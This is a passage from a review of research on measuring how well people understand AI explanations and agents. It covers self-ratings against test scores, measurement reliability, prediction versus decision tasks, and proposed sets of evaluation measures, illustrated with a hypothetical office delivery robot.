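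The interviewees mostly read the information in the explanations correctly. When an explanation didn't contain the answer, they rarely noticed, and worked one out from an assumption about how the explanation worked. All nine used the shape of the curves to decide which factors mattered most, although the curves don't show this. Seven assumed that the factors in the smallest set of changes were the most important for the original score.

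Seeing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes. One person ranked the factors from the curves, saw what seemed to be the same ranking in the chart, and took this as proof that the curves could be read that way. A chatbot that answered questions with the right kind of explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never told people what was wrong with their first conclusion.

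Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot called the Explanation Navigator. If someone asks for information that the current explanation can't provide, it gives the reason and then shows an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either the chart or the curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. A second group used a version of the chatbot that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full version.

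Then, without the chatbot, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. Six could not be answered from the explanation, so the right response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| What people had used | Chart: answerable questions right | Chart: unanswerable questions right | Curves: unanswerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 68% | 29% | 16% |
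| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 79% | 50% | 34% |
| Full chatbot | 80% | 66% | 61% |

The chatbot groups may have improved on unanswerable questions partly because they became more willing to choose "cannot tell", especially since they had instructions to look for what the explanation could not provide. But they also did better on the answerable questions about the chart, where greater caution alone would have lowered their scores. Extra practice may have helped too, since they spent about six minutes longer on the study.

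The improvement, whatever its cause, barely showed in people's ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand. The three groups' ratings did not differ significantly, though with about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. A designer who looked only at these ratings would not have known that people given only the curves were wrong about five in six of the unanswerable questions.

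Self-ratings and test scores can differ because people fill gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions and then don't notice the gaps. Suppose the office robot says it took the long corridor because the short one passes three private offices. The person at the desk might conclude that the robot never passes a private office if it can avoid it. The explanation would then seem complete, so the person would rate it highly but wrongly predict a detour around a single office. Someone who wondered how much weight the robot gives to avoiding each office would be more aware of what they don't know, and might give a lower rating.

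### When learning more lowers the rating

In some studies, people learned more about a system without feeling that they understood it better. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied 43 people without technical knowledge of AI, some alone and some in groups. Participants read a short newspaper-style article about an algorithm designed to predict Austrian job-seekers' chances of finding work, and rated their understanding from 1 to 5. They then explored up to 36 explanations of the algorithm's data, workings, use and political background, completed four tasks, and rated their understanding again.

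Afterwards, 20 people rated their understanding the same as before, 12 rated it higher and 11 rated it lower. But in conversation, participants said their understanding had improved. One who chose "good" both times said the second "good understanding" was "much more informed now than the first superficial one". Schmude and colleagues conclude that people rate their understanding relative to the information they know exists. The article made the algorithm look simple, and the 36 explanations showed participants how much more there was to know.

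This is a plausible account of unchanged or lower ratings, but the study can't show that test scores rose while ratings fell, because participants did the tasks only once, after the explanations. The evidence for that comes from earlier work. According to Schmude and colleagues, a 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues found that explanations showing all of a model's workings improved tested understanding but could overwhelm people without expertise and reduce their perceived understanding. Later researchers used similar explanations and found the opposite effect. They attributed the difference to the subject, since the earlier study was about university admissions and theirs was about finance. In a third study, people who received no explanation rated their understanding higher than people who received an accurate one. Detailed explanations can therefore lower ratings, but it isn't yet known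 when they will.

The credit-limit experiment is a small example of the same effect. People who used the chatbot that only pointed out the chart's limits recognised more of the unanswerable questions than people without a chatbot, but they were significantly less likely to agree that the chart was detailed enough. Both groups saw the same kind of chart, but the chatbot users had learned what was missing from it.

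If explanations change people's standards, a self-rating of 4 from someone who has read a newspaper article and a 4 from someone who has read 20 detailed explanations mean different things. Researchers then can't compare such ratings directly, whether they come from different people or from one person before and after an explanation. Schmude and colleagues suggest also asking people how much information they feel they have about the system, which could help reveal a change of standard.

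The illusion of explanatory depth raises a similar problem. A person who struggles to explain how a zip works may then lower their rating of their own understanding because they found a gap in their knowledge, or because they realised that the researchers wanted more detail than they first thought. Only the first reason would mean that they had been overconfident about the question as they originally understood it.

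### Rating one thing and being tested on another

People who ask how something works often want to know how to use it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. People who rate their understanding of a device may likewise be rating how well they could operate it. The person at the desk could honestly give a high rating because they know how to send the robot a parcel, then fail a test on how it weighs time against privacy.

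The wording of a rating question can also lead people to judge the explanation instead of the agent. Participants in the credit-limit experiment rated whether the explanation was easy to understand, and participants in the study by Chen and colleagues rated a robot's messages instead of how well they understood its policy.

Readers, too, may judge themselves against a different test from the one they get. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede, in *The effects of comprehension-test expectancies on metacomprehension accuracy*, found that when people didn't know what kind of test to expect, their self-ratings predicted their scores on memory tests better than their scores on comprehension tests. They had apparently been judging how much they would remember. A participant who remembers every sentence of an agent's explanation might likewise rate their understanding of the plan by how much they remember.

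Self-ratings and test scores can differ even when both are about the same thing. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the test and the rating were both about the agent's goal, but people still overrated the sentence about the next action.

### How much can chance hide?

Ratings and scores can also correlate weakly because both are imprecise. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its results that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. A test with a reliability of 1 contains no random error, and a test on which everybody guesses has a reliability of 0. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

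observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of test × reliability of rating).

Random measurement error weakens the correlation between self-ratings and test scores. Psychologists call this attenuation, and Charles Spearman derived the formula for it in 1904. A correlation is the covariance of two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random errors don't make scores and ratings rise and fall together, so they add nothing to the covariance, but they do increase the standard deviations. On a test with a reliability of 0.31, the standard deviation is about 1.8 times as large as it would be without error (1 / √0.31), so the correlation shrinks by the same factor.

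A reliability of 0.31 is realistic for a very short test. If answers to different questions have an average correlation of 0.1, the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives four questions a reliability of 4 × 0.1 / (1 + 3 × 0.1), or about 0.31. Suppose that people's true understanding and their true opinion of it have a correlation of 0.6, and that researchers measure the opinion with a single rating that has a reliability of 0.6. They should expect to observe

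0.6 × √(0.31 × 0.6) ≈ 0.26.

The underlying relation is fairly strong, even though a correlation of 0.26 looks weak. The observed correlation also varies with who happens to take part. In samples of 100 people, it would usually fall between 0.07 and 0.43, so one study might report almost no relation and another a moderate one.

More questions would help, but only up to a point:

| Questions in the test | Reliability of the test | Expected correlation |
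|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Even a perfect test leaves the correlation well below 0.6, because the single rating is still imprecise. Researchers need to improve both measures.

A weak correlation on a short test is therefore poor evidence that ratings are uninformative, especially when comparing people in the Ms. Pac-Man study, whose scores varied little more than they would by luck alone. This caution applies less to the survey by Silva and colleagues, which had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy. Even if their accuracy measure had a reliability of only 0.31 and their survey one of 0.8, the true correlation would be 0.15 / √(0.31 × 0.8), or about 0.30. The true relation could therefore be moderate, but it is probably not strong.

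Chance can also make people look more overconfident than they are. The people with the lowest scores will include some who understood the agent reasonably well but were unlucky. These people's ratings will seem too high for their scores, and they would probably do better on a second test, which is called regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that regression to the mean accounts for some of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which non-experts overestimate their skills, though researchers disagree about how much.

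Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, so they can't explain why a whole group is overconfident, as people with heatmaps were in the Ms. Pac-Man study. When test scores are at chance level, attenuation explains why confident people don't score higher, but not why they are confident. An illusion of understanding or an invented assumption about what the heatmaps meant could explain that confidence.

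Chance is also a poor explanation when group averages clearly move in opposite directions, as scores and satisfaction did in the study by Huber and colleagues. Imprecise measures make a real difference harder to detect, but they rarely produce a statistically significant difference in the wrong direction.

Research on reading also suggests that imprecise measurement is only part of the answer. *Metacomprehension*, a review of that research, argues that the usual method may itself reduce the accuracy that researchers measure, and short tests probably do lower the correlations. However, the adults who listed keywords after a delay reached a gamma of about 0.70, which would hardly be possible if the tests were too unreliable to show a strong relation. The readers who reached only 0.27 without the keywords must therefore have been worse at judging what they had understood.

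## Does a good test score show that someone understands the agent?

When self-ratings and test scores disagree, researchers usually trust the test scores. That is reasonable only if people need to understand the agent to score well, and there are several ways to score well without understanding it.

### Right predictions, wrong rule

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, the study with the artificial curves, is one of the few that asked people both to predict an AI's decisions and to name the rule behind them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues divided 200 people into four groups and gave each group heatmaps of a different quality. In one group, the highlighted part of the curve lay entirely on the bump whose direction decided the class. In the other groups, the researchers slid the highlight sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it lay on the bump.

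| Share of the highlight on the bump | People | Average accuracy | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People with the two worst kinds of heatmap were clearly less accurate than people with fully correct ones. The comparison between 100% and 85% correct heatmaps was inconclusive, since the true difference could be anything from 15 points in favour of the fully correct heatmaps to 2 points against them. Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 10 points or more between 70% and 55% correct heatmaps, and they suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. But people who scored 54.4% were only 4.4 points above guessing, so a 10-point drop was hardly possible.

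Twenty-three of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps got at least 16 of the 20 test questions right. When asked after the test what pattern they thought the AI used, 12 of these 23 correctly named the bumps, nine named something else and two reported no pattern. Wrong answers in the study included the curve's overall trend and how much it varied. Luck can't explain the scores of the 11 who didn't name the bumps, because a person who guesses gets 16 or more right only about once in 170 tests.

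Some of them may have used the right rule but described it badly. A person who chose class A whenever the highlighted part looked like a hill might write "upward trend", and the researchers would mark that as wrong. The two coders also initially disagreed on 27 of the 200 answers. Under Speith and colleagues' account, these people could predict but not explain, and a test of prediction alone would not have distinguished them from the 12 who could do both.

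People can also understand the rule but score badly. In the 85% group, nine of the 17 people who named the right rule got fewer than 16 questions right. The highlight was partly in the wrong place, so they may not have known where to look. Another 23 people across the four groups described only the heatmap, saying for example that the AI "focused on the hot areas", so they may never have connected the heatmap with the curve underneath.

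### Were ratings informative only when explanations were correct?

Participants also rated five statements about the explanations. Among those shown fully correct heatmaps, the ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups the correlations were mostly near zero, except for one statement about helpfulness (0.25 and 0.22). Yet 40% of the 70% group and 37% of the 55% group agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 59% of those with correct heatmaps.

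As in the Ms. Pac-Man study, scores close to chance partly explain the low correlations. A standard formula estimates a test's reliability from the number of questions *n*, the average number of right answers *M* and the standard deviation *s*:

reliability = *n* / (*n* − 1) × (1 − *M*(*n* − *M*) / (*n* × *s*²)).

With fully correct heatmaps, *M* was 13.8 and *s* was 4.74, which gives 0.85. The same calculation gives about 0.67, 0.29 and 0.21 for the other three groups. If nothing else had changed, a correlation of 0.43 in the first group would therefore have shrunk to about 0.25 in the 70% group and 0.21 in the 55% group.

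Unreliable scores would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.38 in the 85% group, where the actual correlations were mostly near zero. They can't explain that result, but with 51 people in each group, chance could. It would take a larger study to show that a slightly inaccurate explanation makes people's ratings worthless.

### What the artificial task gains and what it costs

Most earlier experiments on the correctness of explanations used pictures, which people can often classify without help. Baer and colleagues cite a study in which people frequently succeeded even though the heatmaps pointed to the wrong parts of the image. Nobody has useful intuitions about an unlabelled, wandering curve, so people who predicted well must have got something from the heatmap. A simulated AI also lets researchers set the correctness of an explanation to 85%. They can't do that with a real classifier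 because they rarely know exactly why it made a decision.

The equivalent for the office robot would be a map of coloured zones with no names. Participants couldn't use what they know about private offices, so they would have to use the explanation to learn that the robot avoids blue zones.

This control limits what the study can show. The simulated AI was never wrong, so an explanation that was right about the AI was also right about the task. The study therefore can't show whether people would notice an AI following a bad rule, which a supervisor needs to do. The rule also fits into one sentence, while an agent may weigh several considerations over dozens of steps. Real heatmaps have errors other than being shifted sideways. Every group saw some heatmap, so we can't tell from the results whether the poor ones misled people or just didn't help.

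### Asking what one would do oneself

Outside such artificial tasks, people can often predict an agent by imagining themselves in its place. According to simulation theory, people commonly predict each other this way. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) traces the theory to a 1986 paper by Gordon.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) found signs that people base their predictions about a language model on what they would choose themselves. In the study, 300 people made choices in nine problems involving money, then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a user, with a bonus for accurate predictions. One problem asked how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. On average, participants gave 27 and predicted that the chatbot would give 32, but GPT-4o gave 49. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose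 than to what GPT-4o chose.

People's predictions also tended to follow their own choices. In one problem, a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate. GPT-4o cooperated about 10% of the time. The study's regression estimates imply that people who cooperated predicted a rate of about 58%, while people who defected predicted about 43%. The defectors' predictions were 15 points closer to the truth, apparently because their own choice happened to match the model's usual one.

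The participants' predictions for a tenth problem they had not faced followed their own choices in similar problems, so they weren't just repeating remembered answers. He and colleagues also found no evidence that people with more experience of such AI predicted more accurately.

People may do the same when they watch an agent learn. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) reports that observers often explained a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour by its goals, but that these explanations could reflect the observers' own interpretation of the task. In the office, a person who hates disturbing colleagues might correctly predict that the robot will take the long corridor, yet not know how it weighs privacy against time.

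### Following an explanation step by step

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people arrive at their predictions. They first asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms. Each item had six attributes, such as alcohol content. They called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about wine or poisonous mushrooms.

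The students saw two kinds of explanation. One gave a weight for each attribute. Multiplying each attribute by its weight and adding up the results gives a total, and the class depends on whether the total is above or below zero. The other was a decision tree, which asks a series of questions such as whether the alcohol content is above 11. For forward prediction the students named the class, and for counterfactual prediction they changed one attribute to make the AI switch class. They used seven strategies:

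| Task | Explanation | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Weights | Multiplies and adds roughly, skipping attributes that seem minor |
| Forward | Weights | Ignores the exact weights and notes only which way each attribute pushes |
| Forward | Tree | Follows the branches to the answer |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Calculates how far one attribute must move to bring the total past zero |
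| Counterfactual | Weights | Moves an influential attribute until the answer feels different |
| Counterfactual | Tree | Moves an attribute past a threshold at the top or bottom of the tree |
| Counterfactual | Either | Repeats a change made on an earlier question |

The researchers then tested 340 people online and fitted a computer model of memory, effort and reasoning to each person's answers. In the model, people who ignored the exact weights predicted 73% of the wines correctly, while those who tried the arithmetic got 48%, no better than guessing. Larger numbers in the wine data made the sums harder. Rough arithmetic did better on the mushrooms, scoring 63% compared with 53% for ignoring the weights. A higher score on the wines could therefore come from a vaguer idea of how the AI works. These figures depend on the model correctly identifying who used which strategy, though its average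 forward-prediction scores closely matched people's across 12 conditions (a correlation of 0.91).

In the same study, people predicted 79% of the mushrooms and 75% of the wines correctly with the tree in view, but 64% of each without it. After correction for guessing, the mushroom score fell from 0.57 to 0.28 and the wine score from 0.50 to 0.28, so about half of their performance above chance depended on seeing the tree. Someone can follow a tree like a flow chart without remembering or understanding what it shows about the AI.

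On the counterfactual task, a person could gain points by exaggerating every change. People did better if they moved an attribute well past the point where the explanation said the class would change, because the tree and the weights only approximate the AI, and the smallest change that should have worked often didn't. According to the model, people who had the tree also repeated an earlier change on about 43% of questions, which was quick but the least accurate strategy.

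Even these scores describe a select group, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed their comprehension questions.

A computer program can help researchers find out whether an explanation gives away the answers. To identify promising explanations before a human study, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains a program to use them in the same prediction task that people do. If a simple program can pass the test with the explanations, a person might also pass by learning which explanations go with which answers, without understanding the agent.

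In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people could edit examples during training and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed. When tested on new examples without this help, they predicted the model's output only slightly better than guessing. The explanations didn't improve their predictions, even for linear models, which researchers usually consider easy to interpret.

An explanation can also help on one prediction test and not on another. When Hase and Bansal showed people a similar, typical case as the explanation, accuracy rose by 9.5 points on counterfactual questions but fell by 2.6 points on forward ones, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The counterfactual questions were about altered versions of the explained cases, so people may have learned something about those cases without learning much about the model.

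### Predicting the AI's decision or making one's own

Even a fair prediction test may not show whether an explanation helps people make decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) directly compared predicting an AI's answers with making decisions with its help. Participants saw 24 photographs of food, each with a question such as whether fat made up at least 30% of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI, which was wrong a quarter of the time, answered the same questions. It explained its answers by showing either four plates it had classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

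In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 different people answered the question themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with explanations, 19 saw it without any, and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Predicted it correctly when its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Trust while predicting, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
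| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust while deciding, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

Neither explanation did clearly better on the prediction test. But when people made their own decisions, they overruled the AI's mistakes significantly more often if they saw similar plates than if they saw ingredients. People trusted and preferred the AI with similar plates when they were predicting, but the AI with ingredients when they were deciding, even though the ingredients made them more likely to accept its mistakes.

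Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict what it will do, but they can make a decision while hardly looking at the explanation. In a third study, eight of the 11 people who thought aloud while making decisions preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction test. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations more.

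The conflict is clearer for trust and preference than for test scores. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations in either experiment, and the difference in decisions appeared only when the AI was wrong. The prediction test also had a weakness. It showed people the true fat content, so anyone who always predicted that the AI would be right would have scored about 75%, well above the average of 64%. Scores on a better prediction test might have matched the decisions more closely.

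The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. No independent team appears to have repeated them, but an earlier set of experiments found a similar gap when the same people did both tasks. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict a model's estimate of an apartment's price, then showed them the estimate and asked for their own. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its full formula or only its output.

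People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model, but they followed its good estimates no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. The last test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw either formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw no formula (*p* = .003). The result held in a second experiment with lower prices.

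Being able to predict the model probably didn't cause the problem, because people with the eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting the model and also corrected the mistake less. In another experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. The formulas seem to have drawn people's attention away from the apartment, so someone who knows exactly how a model adds up a price can still fail to notice that the price is absurd.

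Baer and colleagues defend prediction tests as a minimum requirement. They argue that an explanation that can't help people predict an AI in a controlled setting is unlikely to help them make decisions in practice. The food experiments suggest an exception. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A person who sees four plates of fries next to a picture of churros can tell that the AI has made a mistake, even if they can't predict its next answer.

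### Catching a mistake without knowing the planner

People can find errors in a plan by using their own knowledge of the task. The person who notices the churros is using knowledge of food, and anyone who knows the office building can see that the robot's route is wrong if it ends in the broom cupboard. Some participants checked a web agent by redoing its task themselves.

Finding a different planted error would require knowledge of the robot. Suppose a fault makes it choose the short corridor past three private offices, although the long one has a lower total penalty. This looks like a good plan to someone who thinks the robot is designed only to be fast. Only a person who knows the robot's penalty for passing an office can see the fault. If a study mixes both kinds of error and doesn't score them separately, its results can't show how much participants know about the robot.

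Asking for the cause of a mistake also makes the test harder to pass with general knowledge. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* describes an experiment in which 70 people had to work out which features of an agent's surroundings had led it to do something unexpected. For the office robot, a person would have to work out, for example, that it had mistaken the cupboard door for the entrance to the corridor, not just that the cupboard is the wrong place.

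Still, a supervisor may not need to know the cause. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post, argues that explanations are a means to an end and that researchers should define the decision an explanation is meant to improve. That means specifying the possible actions, what the person is uncertain about, how to score each action, and the mix of cases to test on. For the robot's supervisor, the actions might be approving or rejecting a route. A supervisor who rejects nearly all the bad routes and few of the good ones is doing the job well, even if they can't state the cost of passing an office.

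That is a good answer as long as the supervisor can recognise a bad plan. Their score applies only to the mix of cases in the test, and knowledge of one building may be of little use in another. If the robot moves to a hospital and the supervisor doesn't know which rooms it should avoid, they can no longer judge its routes by looking at the map. They would need to know how the robot chooses a route and what mistakes it tends to make.

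## Which sets of measures have been proposed, and what should a study include?

No single test or rating measures everything that matters about a person's understanding, so several groups of researchers have proposed metric batteries, sets of measures to use together. The batteries differ mainly in what their designers think an explanation is for.

### From explanation to performance

Hoffman and colleagues proposed an influential battery in 2018 and revised it in 2023 in *Measures for explainable AI*. They base it on a simple model. People first form a mental model of a system from the instructions that come with it. Good, satisfying explanations improve that mental model, and a better mental model helps people perform well and trust the system only as much as it deserves. Each stage has its own measures:

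- The explanation: researchers who did not build the system check the explanation against a list of good qualities, such as enough detail. Users rate their satisfaction after working with the system.
- The mental model: people do tasks that reveal what they believe about the system.
- Trust: people fill in a trust scale, preferably more than once.
- Performance: researchers measure how well the person and the system do the job together.

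Measuring every stage can show where an explanation fails. Suppose the office robot's explanations helped people predict its routes, but people still rejected good routes. The explanations would have improved people's mental models, so the researchers would know to look for the problem in how people decide whether to accept a route.

The model is only a hypothesis. Hoffman's group calls it deficient as an account of psychology, and some results don't fit it. In the experiment with altered pictures of Pac-Man, for example, the explanations that improved people's understanding did not make them more satisfied.

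### Tasks that reveal a mental model

Hoffman and colleagues list 11 ways to find out what a person believes about a system. Six of them would look like this for the office robot:

| Task | What the person does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Says which corridor the robot will take, how sure they are, and why | Someone has to analyse the reasons, and the choice of maps needs a justification |
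| Retrospection | Watches a replay of their own session and describes what they were thinking | Transcribing and coding the answers takes a long time |
| Diagramming | Draws the things that affect the route and links them | Drawing takes time |
| Self-explanation | Explains the robot's behaviour in their own words | Explaining can itself improve understanding |
| Glitch detection | Finds what is wrong in an explanation of the robot | Researchers have to plant the errors |
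| Nearest neighbour | Picks the diagram closest to what they believe | People can overestimate how much they understand |

The order of the tasks matters because people also learn from self-explanation. If they explain the robot's behaviour before they predict its routes, their prediction scores may be higher than they would have been with the robot's explanation alone.

*Measures for explainable AI* recommends using more than one task, because people can do well on one and badly on another. It cites a study in which people who drew better diagrams were not better at prediction, and another in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even mistaken understanding of it.

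Researchers can score an explanation or a diagram by breaking it into single statements and comparing them with an expert's. Suppose an expert describes the office robot in four statements: each second adds one penalty point, each private office adds 15, the robot adds up these points, and it takes the route with the fewest points. To measure how complete a person's account is, researchers need the share of the expert's statements that the person gave. Someone who says only "it takes the route with the fewest points" would score 25%. Hoffman and colleagues instead suggest calculating what percentage of the user's statements also appear in the expert's account, as a sign of how complete the user's mental model is. The same person would then score 100%, because this percentage measures how much of what they said is right.

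Because these tasks take a lot of work, Hoffman and colleagues propose giving them to just 10 to 12 representative participants and comparing the quality of participants' mental models with their performance. If the two agree, later studies could measure performance alone. But 10 to 12 people are too few for such a decision. With 12 people, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.83, so the true relation could be very strong or absent. A group of that size is more useful for discovering what kinds of mistaken belief people hold.

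### Can people act on an explanation?

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should judge an explanation by its actionability, which they define as its ability to affect what people do. They object that researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it served its purpose for its intended audience.

They consider two purposes. One is debugging, for which they propose the prediction tests of actions, goals, sub-goals and counterfactuals. The other is teamwork between people and agents, for which they propose three measures:

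- Task completion: how much the team gets done, or how well. One earlier study measured how well people solved chess puzzles with an agent's explanations to help them. This is usually easy to measure, but a team can do well without using the explanation.
- Conflict: how often teammates misunderstand each other, attempt the same job or get in each other's way. This is a practical problem in real teams but hard to measure.
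- Time taken: how long people need. This is easy to record but very noisy, and faster teams aren't necessarily more effective.

In their grid world, a soldier might tell a villager that it is about to cross a bridge because a skeleton is approaching. The villager can then move closer and go on farming. If such messages help, the team's score should rise over many rounds. For the office robot, the researchers could count completed deliveries and how often the robot and a person blocked each other in a corridor.

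The definition of actionability needs a qualification, because an explanation can change behaviour for the worse. For example, a persuasive message that leads people to accept a bad route counts as actionable. The proposed measures mostly avoid this problem by scoring whether people predict correctly or the team does well. However, none of them tests whether people can find a bug, even though debugging is one of the two purposes.

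Gyevnar and Towers also object that researchers often apply recommendations like Hoffman's without a grounding in survey design, which can introduce errors and bias. Ratings may also depend on who takes part and on the wording of each question.

Hoffman's *Measures for explainable AI* addresses part of this, because it recommends other measures besides ratings. It suggests counting how often the person and the system succeed within a set time, or how many cases people need before they reach a required standard. It also suggests testing people's predictions on both typical and unusual cases, and comparing the system with a version whose explanations have been weakened. The paper also covers how easily a person can correct the system, and states that none of its measures is final.

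The criticism therefore applies mainly to researchers who use only the questionnaires from the battery. The battery's format may encourage this. Hoffman's group provides questionnaires that are ready to use, but for mental models and performance it only lists methods, so researchers have to build those tests themselves.

The two proposals also agree on more than the criticism suggests. Gyevnar and Towers want studies to include ratings, both to check whether people's beliefs match their performance and because ratings may show whether people will adopt a system. Hoffman's group warns against assuming that people who predict an AI well have a good mental model of it.

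### What does a supervisor need to know?

Neither battery gives a procedure for deciding which facts about an agent a person needs. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, take one from research on pilots and other people who work with automated systems. Situation awareness means knowing what is going on around you well enough to act. Mica Endsley divided it in 1995 into perceiving the things around you, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them soon. Sanneman and Shah apply the same three levels to explanations:

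1. Perception: what the system did or is doing. Which corridor is the robot in?
2. Comprehension: why it did that, given its goals. Why did it not take the short corridor?
3. Projection: what it will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, or what would have to change for it to act differently. Where will it go if a meeting closes the long corridor?

To write the questions, researchers list the goals and sub-goals of the person's job, the decisions each sub-goal requires, and the information each decision requires at each level. For example, the person at the desk may only need to know when the parcel will arrive, while a supervisor who approves routes needs to know what the robot is trading off. Sanneman and Shah warn that extra information can confuse or overload people, so they also recommend measuring mental workload. The standard questionnaire for this is the NASA Task Load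 Index.

The test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers run a simulation of the job, freeze it at random moments and ask factual questions. Sanneman and Shah give the example of an engineer who monitors a rover on another planet. The engineer has to say how much battery the rover has now (level 1), how much power it needs to reach the next location (level 2), and whether it has enough to get there and do its scientific task (level 3).

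Level 2 is meant to cover why the system acted as it did, but an engineer could answer the level 2 question by remembering the power figure, without knowing why the rover chose that location. Researchers who use the three levels still have to check each question against the definition of its level.

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, used the levels in two experiments with the game Minecraft, in which a person builds a house while a software teammate gathers materials. In the first experiment, 48 people watched three sessions of about ten minutes each, which paused every two minutes for questions. One session gave no explanation, one showed a short phrase about what the teammate was doing, and one showed a small decision tree of how it chose its actions. Neither explanation affected answers about the current state of the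 game, probably because everyone could see both players' screens. Both explanations improved comprehension, but only the tree significantly improved projection compared with no explanation.

In the second experiment, 30 other people built the house themselves, once under each condition. The best explanation now depended on the measure and the person:

| Measure | What worked best |
|---|---|
| Questions about what the teammate would do | Decision tree |
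| Building time, less skilled players | Short phrase |
| Building time, more skilled players | No explanation |
| Ratings of the teammate's intelligence and the working relationship | Decision tree |

Researchers who used only the questions or only the ratings would have recommended the tree for everyone, although it did not help the less skilled players build faster, and explanations slowed the more skilled ones down. The result for skill is tentative because Paleja and colleagues divided the players into 13 novices and 17 experts after seeing two clusters in how fast they had built the house alone. They think that explanations distracted the experts, but this remains a guess, since they gave everyone the workload questionnaire and did not report a significant difference in workload.

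The researchers kept the two experiments separate because pausing a game to ask questions can disrupt how people play, so they did not measure how well the builders understood their teammate. In the second experiment, they assumed that the explanations had the same effect on people who were busy building as on people who were only watching.

*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) adapts the three levels to people inside and outside a self-driving car. Its proposed displays would cover the first two levels by showing what the car is doing and why.

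### How close is a standard?

In spring 2025, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to develop reusable designs for evaluating explanations. They included Sanneman, Speith and Huber, whose proposals and experiments address the same problem. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) report the results in *Explainability in Focus*.

Researchers are far from agreeing on a standard set of measures. Speith found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI across 160 publications, with many overlapping terms. Another participant pointed out that researchers have rarely tried to replicate earlier studies.

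The seminar recommended measuring both perceived and tested understanding, and comparing the two. It suggested asking people how confident they are about each question and analysing the questions individually, because a total score can hide questions that nearly everyone gets wrong. It also distinguished trust from reliance, which is what people do with a system's advice, and noted that Hoffman's trust scale includes concepts other than trust.

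Which measures a study should include depends on its purpose. For someone auditing an AI system, the participants considered it essential to test understanding, but considered reliance and the joint performance of person and AI irrelevant. In their sample study of nurses who choose which patient gets an intensive-care bed, they put joint performance first and made a prediction test optional.

| Proposal | What it measures | What it leaves out | Who has used it |
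|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Quality of the explanation, satisfaction, mental models, curiosity, trust, performance | A ready-made test of understanding; what score is good enough | Teams in a research programme of DARPA, the US military research agency; Baer and colleagues, who used five satisfaction items |
| Gyevnar and Towers | Predictions; team results, conflict and time | Finding faults in a plan | Towers and colleagues, for goal prediction |
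| Sanneman and Shah | Factual knowledge at three levels, workload, trust, team performance | Fixed questions, since each job needs its own; confidence in each answer | Paleja and colleagues; the proposal for self-driving cars |
| Stumpf and colleagues | Perceived and tested understanding, trust, reliance, joint performance, accuracy and stability of the explanation | Exact questions and how many to ask | The seminar's own sample designs for medical images, hiring and intensive care |

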